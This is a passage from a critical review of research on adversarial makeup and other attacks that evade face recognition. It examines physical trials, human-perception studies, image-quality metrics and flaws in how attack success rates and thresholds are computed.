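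The two approaches also suit different users. Somebody trying to pass a guard unnoticed can't wear chevrons, but a protester might, and Borsukiewicz and colleagues have protests and parades in mind. They concede that covering the face would usually be simpler and more effective, and see their patterns as a way to make mass surveillance more expensive. The use of conspicuous paint against face recognition predates most of the recognisers in their table. The artist Adam Harvey coined the term "CV dazzle" for it in 2010, and Dazed's *Can anti-face make-up help you evade AI surveillance?* describes renewed interest among protesters.

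### Other recent trials on real faces

Most other physical trials from 2025 and 2026 use something easier to reproduce than makeup. In *From Pixels to Reality* (2026), volunteers hold a phone displaying a computed pattern near their lower face, and *Ghost Attack* (2026) puts a reflection between the face and the camera.

Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, printed a grey pattern to wear on the forehead. They built it from soft blobs, at each step keeping the blob that most reduced ArcFace's similarity score. Ten people wore it while walking towards a camera, indoors and in daylight. ArcFace misidentified them in 63% to 72% of frames, and FaceNet, which they had not used to design the pattern, did so in 92% to 99%.

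FaceNet is easy to disturb, which may explain some of this apparently remarkable transfer. In the team's digital tests, covering the forehead with a piece of another person's forehead defeated FaceNet in 68.2% of LFW comparisons and ArcFace in only 5.7%. The two FaceNets were also the weakest recognisers against the chevrons. The physical trial reports no rates for bare faces or for an ordinary patch, so it is unclear how much of the 92% to 99% success rate was due to the computed pattern. Guetta and colleagues tested the harder transfer, from FaceNet to ArcFace.

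The grey pattern may also be a useful guide for designing makeup. When Kaznacheev and colleagues allowed colour, the success rate of digital attacks fell from 80.7% to 70.1% on ArcFace and from 86.4% to 58.2% on FaceNet. If attacks can work mainly through light and dark, as contouring does, makeup loses less of its effect when lighting or a camera shifts the colours.

In *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition* (Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues, 2026), designers proposed 120 ways to avoid recognition without computing anything, and the team eventually turned the best into seven disguises. Fourteen people wore them through a hall, a corridor and a control gate. Face recognition performed poorly in the hall and corridor, so the larger study, with 39 people, concentrated on the gate. This supports the suspicion that a dodging attack is more likely to succeed when tested in a corridor.

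Some of the disguises resembled published attacks using glasses or makeup but did not always produce the same results. Petrelli and colleagues take this as a sign that the computed pattern matters more than the object that carries it. The corridor walks also suggest this, since both kinds of makeup were ordinary cosmetics and only the design the team had tested against a recogniser kept people from setting off the alarm.

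## Whether people notice the change

Most papers on adversarial makeup claim that people will not notice it, but the trials on real faces barely tested this. The corridor trial, for example, had no observers. Most of the evidence comes from image-quality scores and online surveys about digital pictures, and these measure several different things.

### Four meanings of "unnoticed"

Suppose Ana posts a photograph to which a generator has added smoky eye makeup. Her sister, who took the original, can tell that the picture has changed. A stranger takes it for an ordinary photograph. A colleague also believes it is real, but wonders why Ana wore so much eye shadow to a morning meeting. Everyone except the stranger knows that the woman is Ana. These reactions show whether people notice the change, believe the photograph is real, find the makeup appropriate, and recognize Ana. Papers often treat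 these four separate questions as one.

| Question | A test that answers it | What adversarial makeup has to achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Can people see a difference from the original? | Show both pictures side by side | Nothing, since the makeup may be visible |
| Does the picture look real? | Mix altered pictures with untouched ones and ask which are real | People accept it about as often as an untouched photograph |
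| Does the makeup look ordinary on this wearer? | Compare it with real makeup, using viewers who don't know the purpose | It arouses no more suspicion than real makeup |
| Do people still recognise the person? | Ask acquaintances to name the person, or strangers to match two photographs | People succeed about as often as with ordinary makeup |

Noise too faint to see passes all four tests at once. Makeup fails the visibility test, so it has to pass the other three separately. When a guard is looking at a real face, the test of whether the picture looks real no longer applies, and the other two matter more.

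### What image-quality scores measure

Papers on adversarial makeup often rely on four scores. Three of them compare an altered picture with its original:

- PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, is 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE), where MSE is the average squared difference between pixel values. A score of 30 decibels means a typical difference of about 8 steps out of 255, and 20 decibels means about 26.
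- SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares small windows of the two pictures for brightness, contrast and pattern. Identical pictures score 1.
- LPIPS passes both pictures through a network trained to recognise visual features and measures how far apart the features are. Its designers tuned it to match people's judgments of similarity. Lower means more similar.

FID, the fourth, compares two sets of pictures. A network turns every picture into a list of features, and the score compares the average μ and the spread Σ of the features in each set:

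FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Tr is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. FID comes closest to measuring whether pictures look real, but it scores the whole set, so a few grotesque faces among a thousand might hardly affect it. The score also depends on the comparison images. If they show only faces without makeup, real makeup will raise the score too.

PSNR treats all pixel changes of the same size alike, wherever they occur. If lipstick changes the 3% of a picture that shows Ana's mouth by 80 steps, the PSNR is about 25 decibels. A smear of the same size and strength across her forehead would score the same, while noise that shifts every pixel by 8 steps would score better, at 30 decibels.

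Hu and colleagues' published scores for AMT-GAN show the problem. PSGAN transfers makeup without trying to mislead face recognition, and TIP-IM adds noise. The typical differences in the table are calculated from the PSNR.

| | Typical pixel difference | PSNR (higher is better) | SSIM (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adv-Makeup | 5 | 34.5 | 0.985 | 4.2 |
| TIP-IM | 6 | 33.2 | 0.921 | 38.7 |
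| AMT-GAN | 27 | 19.5 | 0.787 | 34.4 |
| PSGAN, no attack | 32 | 18.1 | 0.804 | 27.7 |

PSGAN ranks last on PSNR because it is designed to change the colour of a face. TIP-IM, which adds noise, also scores better than PSGAN on SSIM. FID ranks PSGAN ahead of TIP-IM, which seems more sensible, but the best score on all three metrics goes to Adv-Makeup, which leaves most of each picture untouched.

Scores that don't use the original picture also have faults. *How Private is Private?* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve ways of hiding identity in pictures, including Adv-Makeup, AMT-GAN and DiffAM. One of its metrics, BRISQUE, measures statistical signs of distortion, and lower scores are better. Untouched photographs scored 38.4, and the three makeup methods scored between 39.0 and 40.8. Pictures altered by PGD, a standard noise attack, scored 14.9, so BRISQUE rated them as much less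 distorted than the untouched photographs.

The comparison also included a human study, with untouched originals as a control. It found no detectable link between LPIPS and how natural people thought the faces looked. The study ranked at most a dozen methods, so it could easily have missed a moderate link. Still, this is a poor result for LPIPS, the score that comes closest to substituting for human judgment.

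*StyleAdv* (Le and Carlsson, 2024) relies entirely on such substitutes. The paper describes its StyleGAN face edits as imperceptible to humans but reports no test with human viewers. The possible edits include beards, baldness and purple hair, which anyone would notice. Le and Carlsson also acknowledge that their unguided edits sometimes noticeably change whom a face resembles, and that another version leaves small artefacts.

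They report an LPIPS of 0.19 and 0.27 for their two main methods and 0.47 for Fawkes, a tool that adds faint noise to photographs before people post them. *Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible* (2025) reports 0.02 to 0.03 for Fawkes at its middle setting. Differences in noise strength and photographs may explain much of the gap, but the gap means readers can't safely compare LPIPS values across papers.

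### Can people spot an altered face?

In *Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, Spetter-Goldstein, Ruiz and Bargal (2021) tested whether people notice four noise attacks on a FaceNet-type recogniser. They used workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each worker first saw an untouched face and a heavily altered one as examples, then judged ten faces, some altered and some not, as digitally altered, not altered or impossible to tell. Eleven workers judged each face, and the majority answer counted. For each attack, the team collected 1,100 answers from 110 workers about 100 faces.

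The table shows selected results. The limit caps the total size of the change, and the average change is its actual size. DSSIM is a dissimilarity measure based on SSIM.

| Attack and limit | Attack success | Faces judged correctly | Average change | DSSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits, 20 | 99.8% | 54% | 6.7 | 0.033 |
| NES, 25 | 100% | 68% | 6.6 | 0.031 |
| Square, 12 | 85.8% | 71% | 8.5 | 0.033 |
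| NES, 50 | 100% | 82% | 9.1 | 0.062 |
| Square, 18 | 99.0% | 99% | 13.2 | 0.056 |

Bandits and the weaker NES attack changed the pictures by almost the same amount on both measures, but people judged 54% of faces correctly for one and 68% for the other. The stronger Square attack had a slightly lower DSSIM than the stronger NES attack but was much easier to spot. Spetter-Goldstein and colleagues conclude that neither measure tracks human perception well. The two measures also rise and fall together, so reporting both adds little.

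The smaller differences may be due to chance. If each percentage comes from 100 faces, its margin of error is about 10 percentage points. Oddly, Square's accuracy fell from 71% to 60% when the limit rose from 12 to 14, then rose to 95% at 16. The gap between 54% and 99% is far too large to be due to chance.

The paper says that no attack succeeded every time while escaping detection. This is true, but Bandits came very close, with 99.8% success and human accuracy near the 50% that the team treats as guessing. (Because workers could also answer that they couldn't tell, pure guessing might score below 50%.)

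These results count against using pixel measures to judge any attack, including makeup. But they don't show how often people would notice adversarial makeup, because the workers had just seen an example of the noise and knew to look for alterations. A guard or a friend would have no such warning. A viewer might also correctly decide that someone had added lipstick digitally without finding it suspicious.

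### Does the picture look natural?

*Adversarial Camouflage: Hiding Physical-World Attacks with Natural Styles* (Duan, Ma and colleagues, 2020) introduced AdvCam, a method that disguises large changes as something that might occur naturally, such as stains on a street sign. (The paper is unrelated to the similarly titled study of painted stripes and chevrons.) The researchers showed 130 people altered pictures one at a time and asked whether each was "natural and realistic", a question closer to the aim of makeup. Across 1,953 answers, people said yes for 80.7% of AdvCam pictures, 77.3% of pictures with faint noise and 19.0% of pictures with a conspicuous patch.

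AdvCam's lead of 3.4 points over noise is too small to show that it looks more natural. If the published margins are standard errors, as they appear to be, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 8 points. Duan and colleagues claim only that AdvCam is as stealthy as the noise, which is reasonable. The result suggests that people can accept a large change if it looks like something they might ordinarily see.

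However, the pictures showed objects such as backpacks, mailboxes and cannons, and people are probably far more sensitive to small oddities in faces. The paper also doesn't mention testing any unaltered pictures, so it is unclear how close 80.7% is to the score a real photograph would get. Even real items can score badly. In the survey of eyeglass designs by Sharif and colleagues, participants mistook many of the real designs for computer-made ones.

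*Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026) describes a user study of attacks on face-swapping software, including some that work by changing the lighting. Each participant rated 100 pictures from 1 to 5. Of these, 25 were originals, which served as a baseline, and 75 came from three attacks. Everyone used the same monitor in the same room. In a practice round, participants rated two good originals and two pictures with obvious noise. This helps them use the scale consistently, but it also teaches them to look for noise, which could favor a method that changes the lighting.

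### Would people post it?

Many surveys on privacy tools ask people whether they would use the altered picture. Their answers depend on what they notice, but also on their taste and how much they value the protection.

In *Face-Off*, Chandrasekaran, Gao and colleagues (2020) surveyed a total of 423 people in three surveys about a tool that adds noise to faces. In the first two, people looked at 20 pictures with different amounts of noise and said whether they would have any problem uploading each one. One group of 167 saw a portrait, and another of 163 saw a scene in which the face was small. About 40% of the portrait group were willing to upload at least one version. For the scene, most people were willing to upload every version except the noisiest. One participant wondered whether the researchers were showing the same picture repeatedly.

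In the third survey, 93 people uploaded photographs they chose and received altered versions. Nearly all those who cared strongly about privacy were willing to post the result, however strong the noise, while the others became less willing as the noise increased. None of the surveys appears to have included an unaltered picture, so some of the people who refused may not have been willing to post the original either.

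*AuraMask* (Lagogiannis, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against aiming for invisibility. It describes networks trained to mislead face recognition while imitating popular Instagram filters. In two rounds of 315 people each, every participant saw an original image beside a second version and rated how acceptable the second version was. The seven conditions were four of the new filters, the noise tools Fawkes and LowKey, and no change.

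LowKey's pictures were the most similar to the originals by the usual measures but among the least acceptable. The Moon filter, which turns the picture black and white, differed most from the original and was the most acceptable of the altered versions. It scored significantly higher than both noise tools in both rounds. The other three filters also scored higher on average, but the difference was not always statistically significant.

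People can see that a photograph is black and white, but they accept it because photographers often choose that look on purpose. The same reasoning supports hiding an attack in makeup, which people also wear on purpose, although the study did not test makeup. The study was also limited because participants rated strangers' photographs and knew that the filters were for privacy. Lagogiannis and colleagues tested only the weaker version of each filter, which was trained against one recogniser, because the stronger version could distort noses or add ghostly shapes around the person.

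People rarely chose makeup when other kinds of protection were available. In *Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible*, 30 people looked at 20 faces, each protected in five ways, and picked the version they would use. They chose AMT-GAN, which adds makeup, in 4.5% of cases and Fawkes in 27.2%. They chose the paper's own method, PerceptFace, which slightly changes the features of the face, in 64.5%. The paper attributes AMT-GAN's low share to "flashy make-up".

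People could choose only one version, so somebody who liked AMT-GAN second best counted as a vote for something else, and its 4.5% doesn't show how many people found the makeup unacceptable. Reference photographs with lighter makeup might also have made AMT-GAN more popular. Still, the test suggests that people don't find a change attractive just because it is makeup. It is also another case in which scores didn't predict preferences, since Fawkes beat PerceptFace on all five measures of similarity to the original but received fewer than half as many votes.

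### Do people still recognise the wearer?

The PerceptFace study also tested recognition, using celebrities in place of friends. Each participant looked at nine photographs and had to find the three that showed a given celebrity, one of which was a protected version. Participants knew the celebrity in 564 trials and picked out the protected photograph in 513 of them (91%).

This result is encouraging for PerceptFace, but there is no comparable figure for how often participants found the two unaltered photographs. The pictures usually included the upper body, so hair and clothes could have helped. The test did not include AMT-GAN or any other makeup method.

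According to research summarised in *Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible*, people recognise those they know well even in poor or partial pictures, while recognition of strangers is more easily disturbed. Repeated encounters seem to build a stable mental picture of someone, including their posture, clothes and usual makeup. Ana's friends should therefore recognise her in makeup that would confuse a border officer who has only a small passport photograph to go by.

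Heavy makeup makes faces harder for people to recognise, according to the SPIE article, so an attack that needs it could mislead people as well as the recogniser. This is a particular concern for Lin and colleagues' CycleGAN, which was trained on theatrical transformations.

Some evidence suggests that people and recognisers can be misled together. In *How Private is Private?*, participants judged whether altered faces still showed the same person. Within each family of methods, those that hid identity better from recognisers also hid it better from people. This pattern did not hold across families, because noise attacks can defeat recognisers and leave a face "plainly recognizable".

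The study groups Adv-Makeup and AMT-GAN with other GAN methods and DiffAM with diffusion methods, so the reassuring finding about noise doesn't necessarily apply to makeup. Some of the other methods in those groups deliberately replace the face, which could account for much of the agreement. But the result is consistent with the suspicion that generators succeed partly by changing the person's features. So is the NEC team's survey, in which nearly a quarter of answers said the original and edited faces did not show the same person.

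A change can also go unnoticed because it is too small to mislead a recogniser. In the same comparison, the pictures from Adv-Makeup looked almost identical to the originals, and a group of recognisers working together matched each one to its original. A claim that people don't notice an attack means little unless the same pictures also mislead the recogniser. Spetter-Goldstein and colleagues avoided this problem by showing their workers only attacks that had succeeded.

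### When makeup looks ordinary

None of these human studies tests whether adversarial makeup looks ordinary on a particular wearer. This surely depends on who wears it and where. Red lipstick and dark eye shadow attract little attention at a party but more at a swimming pool. In many societies, the same makeup on a man would attract attention in almost any setting.

Gender seriously weakens the claim that makeup is inconspicuous. Half of the participants in the corridor trial were men, and even everyday colours may look unusual on a man's eyelids. A generator's discriminator doesn't solve this problem. If it was trained on photographs of women, it can reward realistic-looking makeup that few men would wear to the office. Age and local custom presumably matter as well.

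Whether people notice the change also depends on how large the face appears and how closely they look. Someone scrolling past a group photograph sees a face a few millimetres high, while an officer at a passport desk sees it from a metre away and may have a reason to examine it. The difference between the portrait and the scene in *Face-Off* shows how much the size of a face in a picture can affect what people accept.

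Ana's colleagues will recognise her in almost any makeup, and because they know what she normally wears, they are also the most likely to find a new style odd. A guard who has never met her will probably judge her against everyone else in the queue. Makeup for a photograph that friends will see therefore has to be close to her usual style, but at a checkpoint it only has to look ordinary among the people there.

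### What a sound test would look like

A good test would use ordinary makeup as its control. Suppose a team recruits 15 men and 15 women and photographs each of them with a bare face, in ordinary makeup and in adversarial makeup. The same artist applies both designs without knowing which is which, and the team matches them for colour and intensity. Raters also see a few pictures of people in bold face paint. If they don't react to those, they aren't paying attention or the task is too insensitive.

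The raters must not know what the test is about, so the instructions don't mention makeup or face recognition. Each rater sees one picture, plays the part of a security officer and decides whether to ask the person for a second check. The team asks only afterwards what, if anything, seemed unusual. A separate group of people who know the participants tries to name them, which measures recognition separately from suspicion.

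Suppose ten raters judge each person in each condition, giving 300 judgments per condition. They stop 36 of the people in ordinary makeup (12%) and 45 of those in adversarial makeup (15%). The 95% confidence interval for the difference is

0.15 − 0.12 ± 1.96 · √(0.15 · 0.85 / 300 + 0.12 · 0.88 / 300) = 0.03 ± 0.055

or from about −2.5 to 8.5 percentage points. The team could truthfully report that it found no significant difference. But the data would also be compatible with an increase of 8 points, which would raise the wearer's chance of being stopped by two-thirds.

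To support a claim that the makeup is inconspicuous, the team should decide in advance how large an increase would be acceptable, say 5 points, and show that the whole interval lies below that limit. This result does not meet that standard. With 1,200 judgments per condition and the same percentages, the interval would run from 0.3 to 5.7 points, which would show that adversarial makeup attracts slightly more suspicion but would not rule out an increase above 5 points.

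The calculation treats all 300 judgments as independent, which is too optimistic. If one participant looks nervous in the adversarial photograph, all ten raters may stop her for that reason, so adding raters cannot make up for having too few participants. The team should therefore calculate the interval by repeatedly resampling the 30 participants, keeping the judgments about each one together. *How Private is Private?* also resamples people rather than individual images for its machine scores on still pictures.

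The team should also report results for men and women separately and include bare faces in the comparison. Suppose the raters stop 5% of men with bare faces, 20% in ordinary makeup and 21% in adversarial makeup. The computed pattern would add almost no suspicion beyond that raised by ordinary makeup, but a man who wore it would still be about four times as likely to be stopped as he would be with no makeup.

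## How attack success is measured, and what the measurements miss

Adversarial makeup fails if the recogniser still identifies the wearer, even if the makeup looks natural to people. Most papers calculate the attack success rate in nearly the same way, but small choices in the calculation can double or halve the result.

### Training on three recognisers and attacking the fourth

Most teams test their attacks as the Adv-Makeup and AMT-GAN teams did, using three of four public recognisers (IR152, IRSE50, FaceNet and MobileFace) as surrogates and attacking the fourth. Because each recogniser takes a turn as the black box, researchers call this leave-one-out testing. For impersonation, Yin and colleagues define the success rate as

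ASR = (100 / *N*) · Σᵢ 1[cos(*F*(*t*ᵢ), *F*(*x*′ᵢ)) > τ]

Here *F* is the black-box recogniser, *x*′ᵢ is an altered face, *t*ᵢ is a photograph of its target and *N* is the number of such pairs. The bracket equals 1 if the similarity is above the threshold τ and 0 otherwise. A dodging test instead counts the pairs in which the altered face scores below τ against a photograph of the same person.

The threshold is meant to give a false-accept rate of 1%. Researchers set it by comparing photographs of many different people and choosing the score that only 1% of the pairs exceed. With 500 people there are 124,750 pairs, so about 1,250 should score above the threshold.

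Leave-one-out testing prevents a team from reporting success on the recognisers it trained against. But researchers have used the same four recognisers since 2021, and those networks date from 2016 to 2019. A team can also compare versions of its method on all four before publishing, so the held-out recogniser isn't quite as unfamiliar as one the team has never tested.

The choice of target photograph also matters, because makeup computed to match one picture of Bea might match only that picture. Sun and colleagues therefore tested DiffAM against photographs of the targets that they had not used in training.

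### Thirteen methods and one set of thresholds

Parlayıcı and colleagues examined how research teams had evaluated thirteen methods published between 2021 and 2026. They read the evaluation code for ten, but had to rely on the attack code or the paper for the other three. Most of the tests skipped the alignment step that deployed systems normally perform.

| What the recogniser receives in the test | Methods |
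|---|---|
| An aligned crop | TIP-IM |
| A box around the face, not aligned | AMT-GAN, CLIP2Protect, Salar and colleagues' method, Protego |
| The whole photograph | Adv-Makeup, DiffAM, Adv-Diffusion, GIFT, TCA², DiffPrivate, DiffProtect |
| Not documented | Adv-CPG |

None of the methods after TIP-IM (2021) whose evaluation the team could read aligns faces. Adv-Makeup is a partial exception among the rest, because its test photographs came from an already aligned dataset. Within one project, Salar and colleagues cropped photographs to a box for impersonation but used the whole photograph for dodging.

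Ten of the thirteen methods use the same four thresholds. Parlayıcı and colleagues traced them to Adv-Makeup's code from July 2021. AMT-GAN's code contained them by April 2022, and other teams then copied them, matching to six decimal places. None of the papers explains where the numbers came from.

A threshold is only correct for the front end that produced the scores. Whole photographs share framing and sometimes background, so the embeddings of different people are more similar than they are with aligned crops, and more pairs of different people exceed any given threshold. Parlayıcı and colleagues measured the effect on 500 unaltered photographs from FFHQ, a collection of high-quality portraits.

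| Recogniser | Inherited threshold | Threshold for 1%, aligned crops | Threshold for 1%, whole images | False accepts at inherited threshold, aligned crops | False accepts at inherited threshold, whole images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR152 | 0.167 | 0.179 | 0.202 | 1.41% | 2.32% |
| IRSE50 | 0.241 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 1.82% | 3.67% |
| FaceNet | 0.409 | 0.467 | 0.483 | 2.04% | 2.38% |
| MobileFace | 0.302 | 0.288 | 0.402 | 0.79% | 5.36% |

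The inherited thresholds let through fairly close to 1% of strangers on aligned crops, but between 2.3% and 5.4% on whole images. The difference is smallest for FaceNet, whose two rates are nearly the same.

FFHQ doesn't label who is in each picture, so the team repeated the measurement on 500 people from CelebA-HQ, which has identity labels. The false-accept rates on whole images were 4.5% for IR152, 4.6% for IRSE50, 1.5% for FaceNet and 8.9% for MobileFace. These rates probably help explain why so many unaltered CelebA-HQ photographs already matched a target in *Protecting Facial Privacy*. The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, because AMT-GAN's code crops a box and its test had only four targets, but FaceNet is lowest and MobileFace highest in both.

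### How a low threshold affects the two goals

Suppose a team feeds whole photographs to MobileFace and uses the inherited threshold of 0.302, when 0.402 would be correct. Five altered photographs receive similarity scores of 0.25, 0.32, 0.35, 0.38 and 0.55.

If these scores measure similarity to the target, one of the five counts as a successful impersonation at a threshold of 0.402 and four do at 0.302, so the lower threshold raises the success rate from 20% to 80%. If they measure similarity to the person's own photograph, four count as successful dodges at 0.402 and one does at 0.302, so the lower threshold reduces the rate from 80% to 20%.

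A threshold that is too low therefore penalises dodging and flatters impersonation, the result that most papers on protecting photographs put first.

### Rescoring AMT-GAN and DiffAM

To measure the effect on real methods, Parlayıcı and colleagues reran AMT-GAN and DiffAM and scored the resulting pictures with the inherited thresholds, then again with thresholds recalibrated for each front end. The table shows the average impersonation rate over the four recognisers.

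| Method and front end | Inherited thresholds | Recalibrated thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| AMT-GAN, whole image | 30.2% | 14.1% |
| AMT-GAN, aligned crop | 17.4% | 12.8% |
| DiffAM, whole image | 31.6% | 14.7% |
| DiffAM, aligned crop | 25.9% | 22.8% |

Correcting the threshold more than halved the success rates of both AMT-GAN and DiffAM on the same whole images. Alignment does not explain the drop, because with correct thresholds, aligning the faces lowered AMT-GAN's success rate by only 1.3 points, which is within the margin of error, and raised DiffAM's by 8.1 points. Nearly all of DiffAM's gain came from MobileFace, whose correct threshold is much lower for aligned crops.

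Both attacks still work to some extent. If the threshold really admits 1% of strangers, a 14% success rate is far above what unaltered faces would achieve, though much less impressive than 30%.

These figures come from reruns and do not correct the published results. AMT-GAN's 30.2% comes from 149 photographs and is below the 44.9% average reported in its own paper. The gap is larger for DiffAM, for which Sun and colleagues report an average of 75.79% on CelebA-HQ, against 31.6% in the rerun at the same thresholds.

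Neither the threshold nor the scoring can explain that second gap. DiffAM's own evaluation code gave 30.8% on the rerun's pictures, so the difference must arise when the method generates them. Parlayıcı and colleagues used the released code and settings, with small changes to make the code run on current software. One possible explanation they checked is that Sun and colleagues averaged over five makeup references, while the released code uses one by default. With one target, averaging over five references raised the rate from 33.8% to 40.0%, closing only 15% of the gap. The original study also divided its photographs among four targets, while the rerun tested the same 100 photographs against all four, but most of the gap remains unexplained.

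Success also varied more in the reruns than in the original paper. Sun and colleagues found that it ranged only from 76.0% to 79.1% across five makeup styles. In the rerun, the average for one target ranged from 33.8% to 52.8%, depending on the reference. Changing the target mattered even more, with success on IRSE50 at 2% for one target and 64% for another. Many papers use a thousand photographs but only four targets, so their averages may depend heavily on the choice of targets.

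### One method, several success rates

The figures for Adv-Makeup, the eye-shadow attack, also differ widely between papers. Yin and colleagues report that it impersonated the target on IRSE50 in 59.06% of cases. *Protecting Facial Privacy* reports 29.64% for its rerun. Both tests took their source faces from the LADN makeup dataset, but the original paired each of 100 faces with 10 targets, while the rerun paired each of 332 faces with one.

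| Black-box recogniser | Adv-Makeup's own paper | Rerun | Unaltered faces in the rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRSE50 | 59.06% | 29.64% | 2.71% |
| IR152 | 23.25% | 10.03% | 3.61% |
| FaceNet | 33.17% | 0.97% | 0.60% |
| MobileFace | 63.74% | 22.38% | 5.11% |

On FaceNet, the eye shadow worked in a third of cases in the original test but had practically no effect in the rerun. Yin and colleagues don't report how often the unaltered faces matched their targets, so some of their pairs may have been easy to begin with. The two teams' code also prepares the images differently, and the team behind the rerun was promoting a competing method, so it had less reason to get the best results from Adv-Makeup. Nobody has worked out how much each of these explains the gap, so neither number is reliable on its own as the method's success rate.

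AMT-GAN has the same problem. Parlayıcı and colleagues point out that the paper on Adv-CPG, a 2025 method, lists AMT-GAN's success rate on CelebA-HQ as 53.3% against IRSE50 and 4.9% against FaceNet. AMT-GAN's own paper gives 77.0% and 16.6%. Both papers state the same thresholds and dataset.

In their table comparing DiffAM with AMT-GAN, Sun and colleagues reuse AMT-GAN's original figures, so DiffAM's lead there comes from comparing experiments by two different teams.

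### When the front end removes the attack

The threshold accounts for the drop in the two makeup methods, but Parlayıcı and colleagues also found that alignment itself caused very large losses for noise attacks used for dodging. In their main test, on 1,000 FFHQ photographs, they used a standard noise attack called MI-FGSM that could change each pixel value by up to 16 steps. It dodged the black-box recogniser in 54.8% of cases when the recogniser received whole photographs. The rate fell to 24.4% when software aligned and cropped the same files first, even though the team had calibrated the thresholds correctly for both front ends.

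They then added the steps of a realistic front end one at a time, using 300 photographs:

| Step added | Change in dodging success |
|---|---|
| Cropping to the face | −4.7 points |
| Resampling the face at its new size | −26.6 points |
| Rotating the face upright | −1.5 points |
| Using landmarks found on the altered picture | +1.8 points |

Resampling causes most of the drop in attack success. The whole-image test shrinks a 256-pixel photograph to 112 pixels, while alignment shrinks only a region of about 199 pixels to the same size. The aligned face is therefore 1.28 times larger, and the software samples the noise at different points from those the attack was designed for. Even without a change in scale, moving the sampling points by half an output pixel reduced the noise attack's success on IR152 from 66.0% to 10.5%.

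The team's own attack, which concentrates its changes on the face, fell much less, from 92.9% to 86.0%. TIP-IM rose from 17.8% to 42.9% after alignment because it computes its noise on aligned faces. So the usual test can overstate the success of some methods and understate that of others, which can put them in the wrong order.

An experiment with the commercial service Face++ suggests that the aligned test is more realistic than the whole-image test. On 99 photographs, MI-FGSM succeeded 72% of the time in the whole-image test, 13% after alignment, and 13.1% against Face++.

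Success rates can also hide how much an alignment step changes the scores. Very weak noise has little success to lose, and very strong noise succeeds either way. The team therefore proposes a measure that needs no threshold. For dodging, the safety margin under a front end is τ − cos, which is positive when the attack succeeds. Subtracting the whole-image margin from the aligned one gives

(τ_aligned − cos_aligned) − (τ_whole − cos_whole)

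An unaltered photograph has a cosine of 1 with itself under both front ends, so for that picture the expression reduces to τ_aligned − τ_whole. Removing this baseline leaves

cos_whole − cos_aligned

A negative result means the face looks more like its owner after alignment, so the whole-image test overstated the protection. When the team varied the noise strength, the loss in success rate varied by a factor of 8.2, while this measure varied by a factor of only 1.34.

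Resampling may weaken makeup attacks less than noise attacks. AMT-GAN lost 2.0 points and DiffAM lost 1.2 when the sampling positions moved by half a pixel, so neither attack seems to depend on exact pixel positions. But those were impersonation tests, and the team did not measure how alignment affects makeup dodging, so the 56% loss for noise can't be assumed to apply to makeup.

### Changing the face detector

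Croft, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, tested an earlier part of the front end, the software that finds the face. They used seven face detectors and three noise attacks on 3,000 CelebA-HQ photographs. They computed the noise with the same ArcFace model that they used as the recogniser, so only the front end was unknown to the attacker.

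When the detector was also the same, dodging succeeded in at least 99% of cases. With a different detector, the rate fell as low as 22%, although switching between detectors that draw very similar boxes made almost no difference. For example, noise computed with the MTCNN detector still worked in 98% to 99% of cases with RetinaFace.

The method used to shrink the picture mattered much less. Switching between three common interpolation methods barely changed the similarity scores.

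The noise added to a picture can weaken its own attack by moving the box that the face detector draws. Croft and colleagues found that this happened in two of three attacks, even though the attacker knew both the detector and the recogniser. For one of them, similarity to the original photograph rose from −0.58 to −0.30. Computing the noise over several detectors and image sizes made all three attacks more reliable on unfamiliar front ends.

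Croft and colleagues used photographs that were already aligned and did not test alignment as a separate step, which probably explains why the detector mattered so much. When Parlayıcı and colleagues aligned faces to a template after detection, MI-FGSM had nearly the same success rate with MTCNN (24.4%) as with RetinaFace (25.2%). A system that only crops a box around the face does not make this correction. Croft and colleagues also set their threshold to accept 5% of strangers, so their success rates can't be compared directly with those from tests that accept 1%.

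### Matching someone else without losing one's own match

Even with correct thresholds, an impersonation rate doesn't measure privacy, because Ana can match Bea and still match her own photographs.

Simple geometry shows how much room there is. Suppose the embeddings of Ana and Bea are at right angles. For any altered face *x*,

cos²(*x*, Ana) + cos²(*x*, Bea) ≤ 1

At a threshold of 0.40, a face that only just matches Bea can still have a similarity of up to √(1 − 0.40²), or about 0.92, with Ana. Similarity to Bea guarantees a dodge only if it exceeds about 0.92, well above the 0.40 needed for impersonation.

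In *Rethinking Impersonation and Dodging Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2024) call pictures that match two people "multi-identity samples". They argue that an attack tends to end close to the boundary where the surrogate model starts to accept the picture as the target. By then, the surrogate may also have stopped matching the picture to its owner. Another recogniser's boundaries are in different places, so it can match the picture to the target while still matching it to the owner.

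Experiments with noise on LFW photographs show that attack success can vary widely with the recogniser and with whether success means impersonation or dodging. An impersonation attack computed on MobileFace, with a limit of 10 steps per pixel value, dodged MobileFace in 99.2% of cases. On other recognisers it impersonated the target in 25.6% of cases on average, but it dodged IR152 in only 2.2% and FaceNet in 18.2%. The thresholds allowed a false-accept rate of 0.1%. Allowing a rate of 1% would lower the thresholds and make dodging harder still.

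Adding a dodging term to the loss helped a little, but dodging and impersonation compete for the same pixels. Zhou and colleagues therefore removed the smallest fifth of the changes and used those pixels to make the face match its owner less closely. Impersonation stayed at about 26% and dodging rose to 5.4% on IR152 and 32.5% on FaceNet, but most of the altered faces still matched their owners.

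Makeup can change a face by far more than 10 steps, so these percentages don't apply to it. But AMT-GAN performed poorly at dodging in Kwon and Zhang's tests, which suggests that makeup attacks can have the same gap.

### Several photographs of the same person

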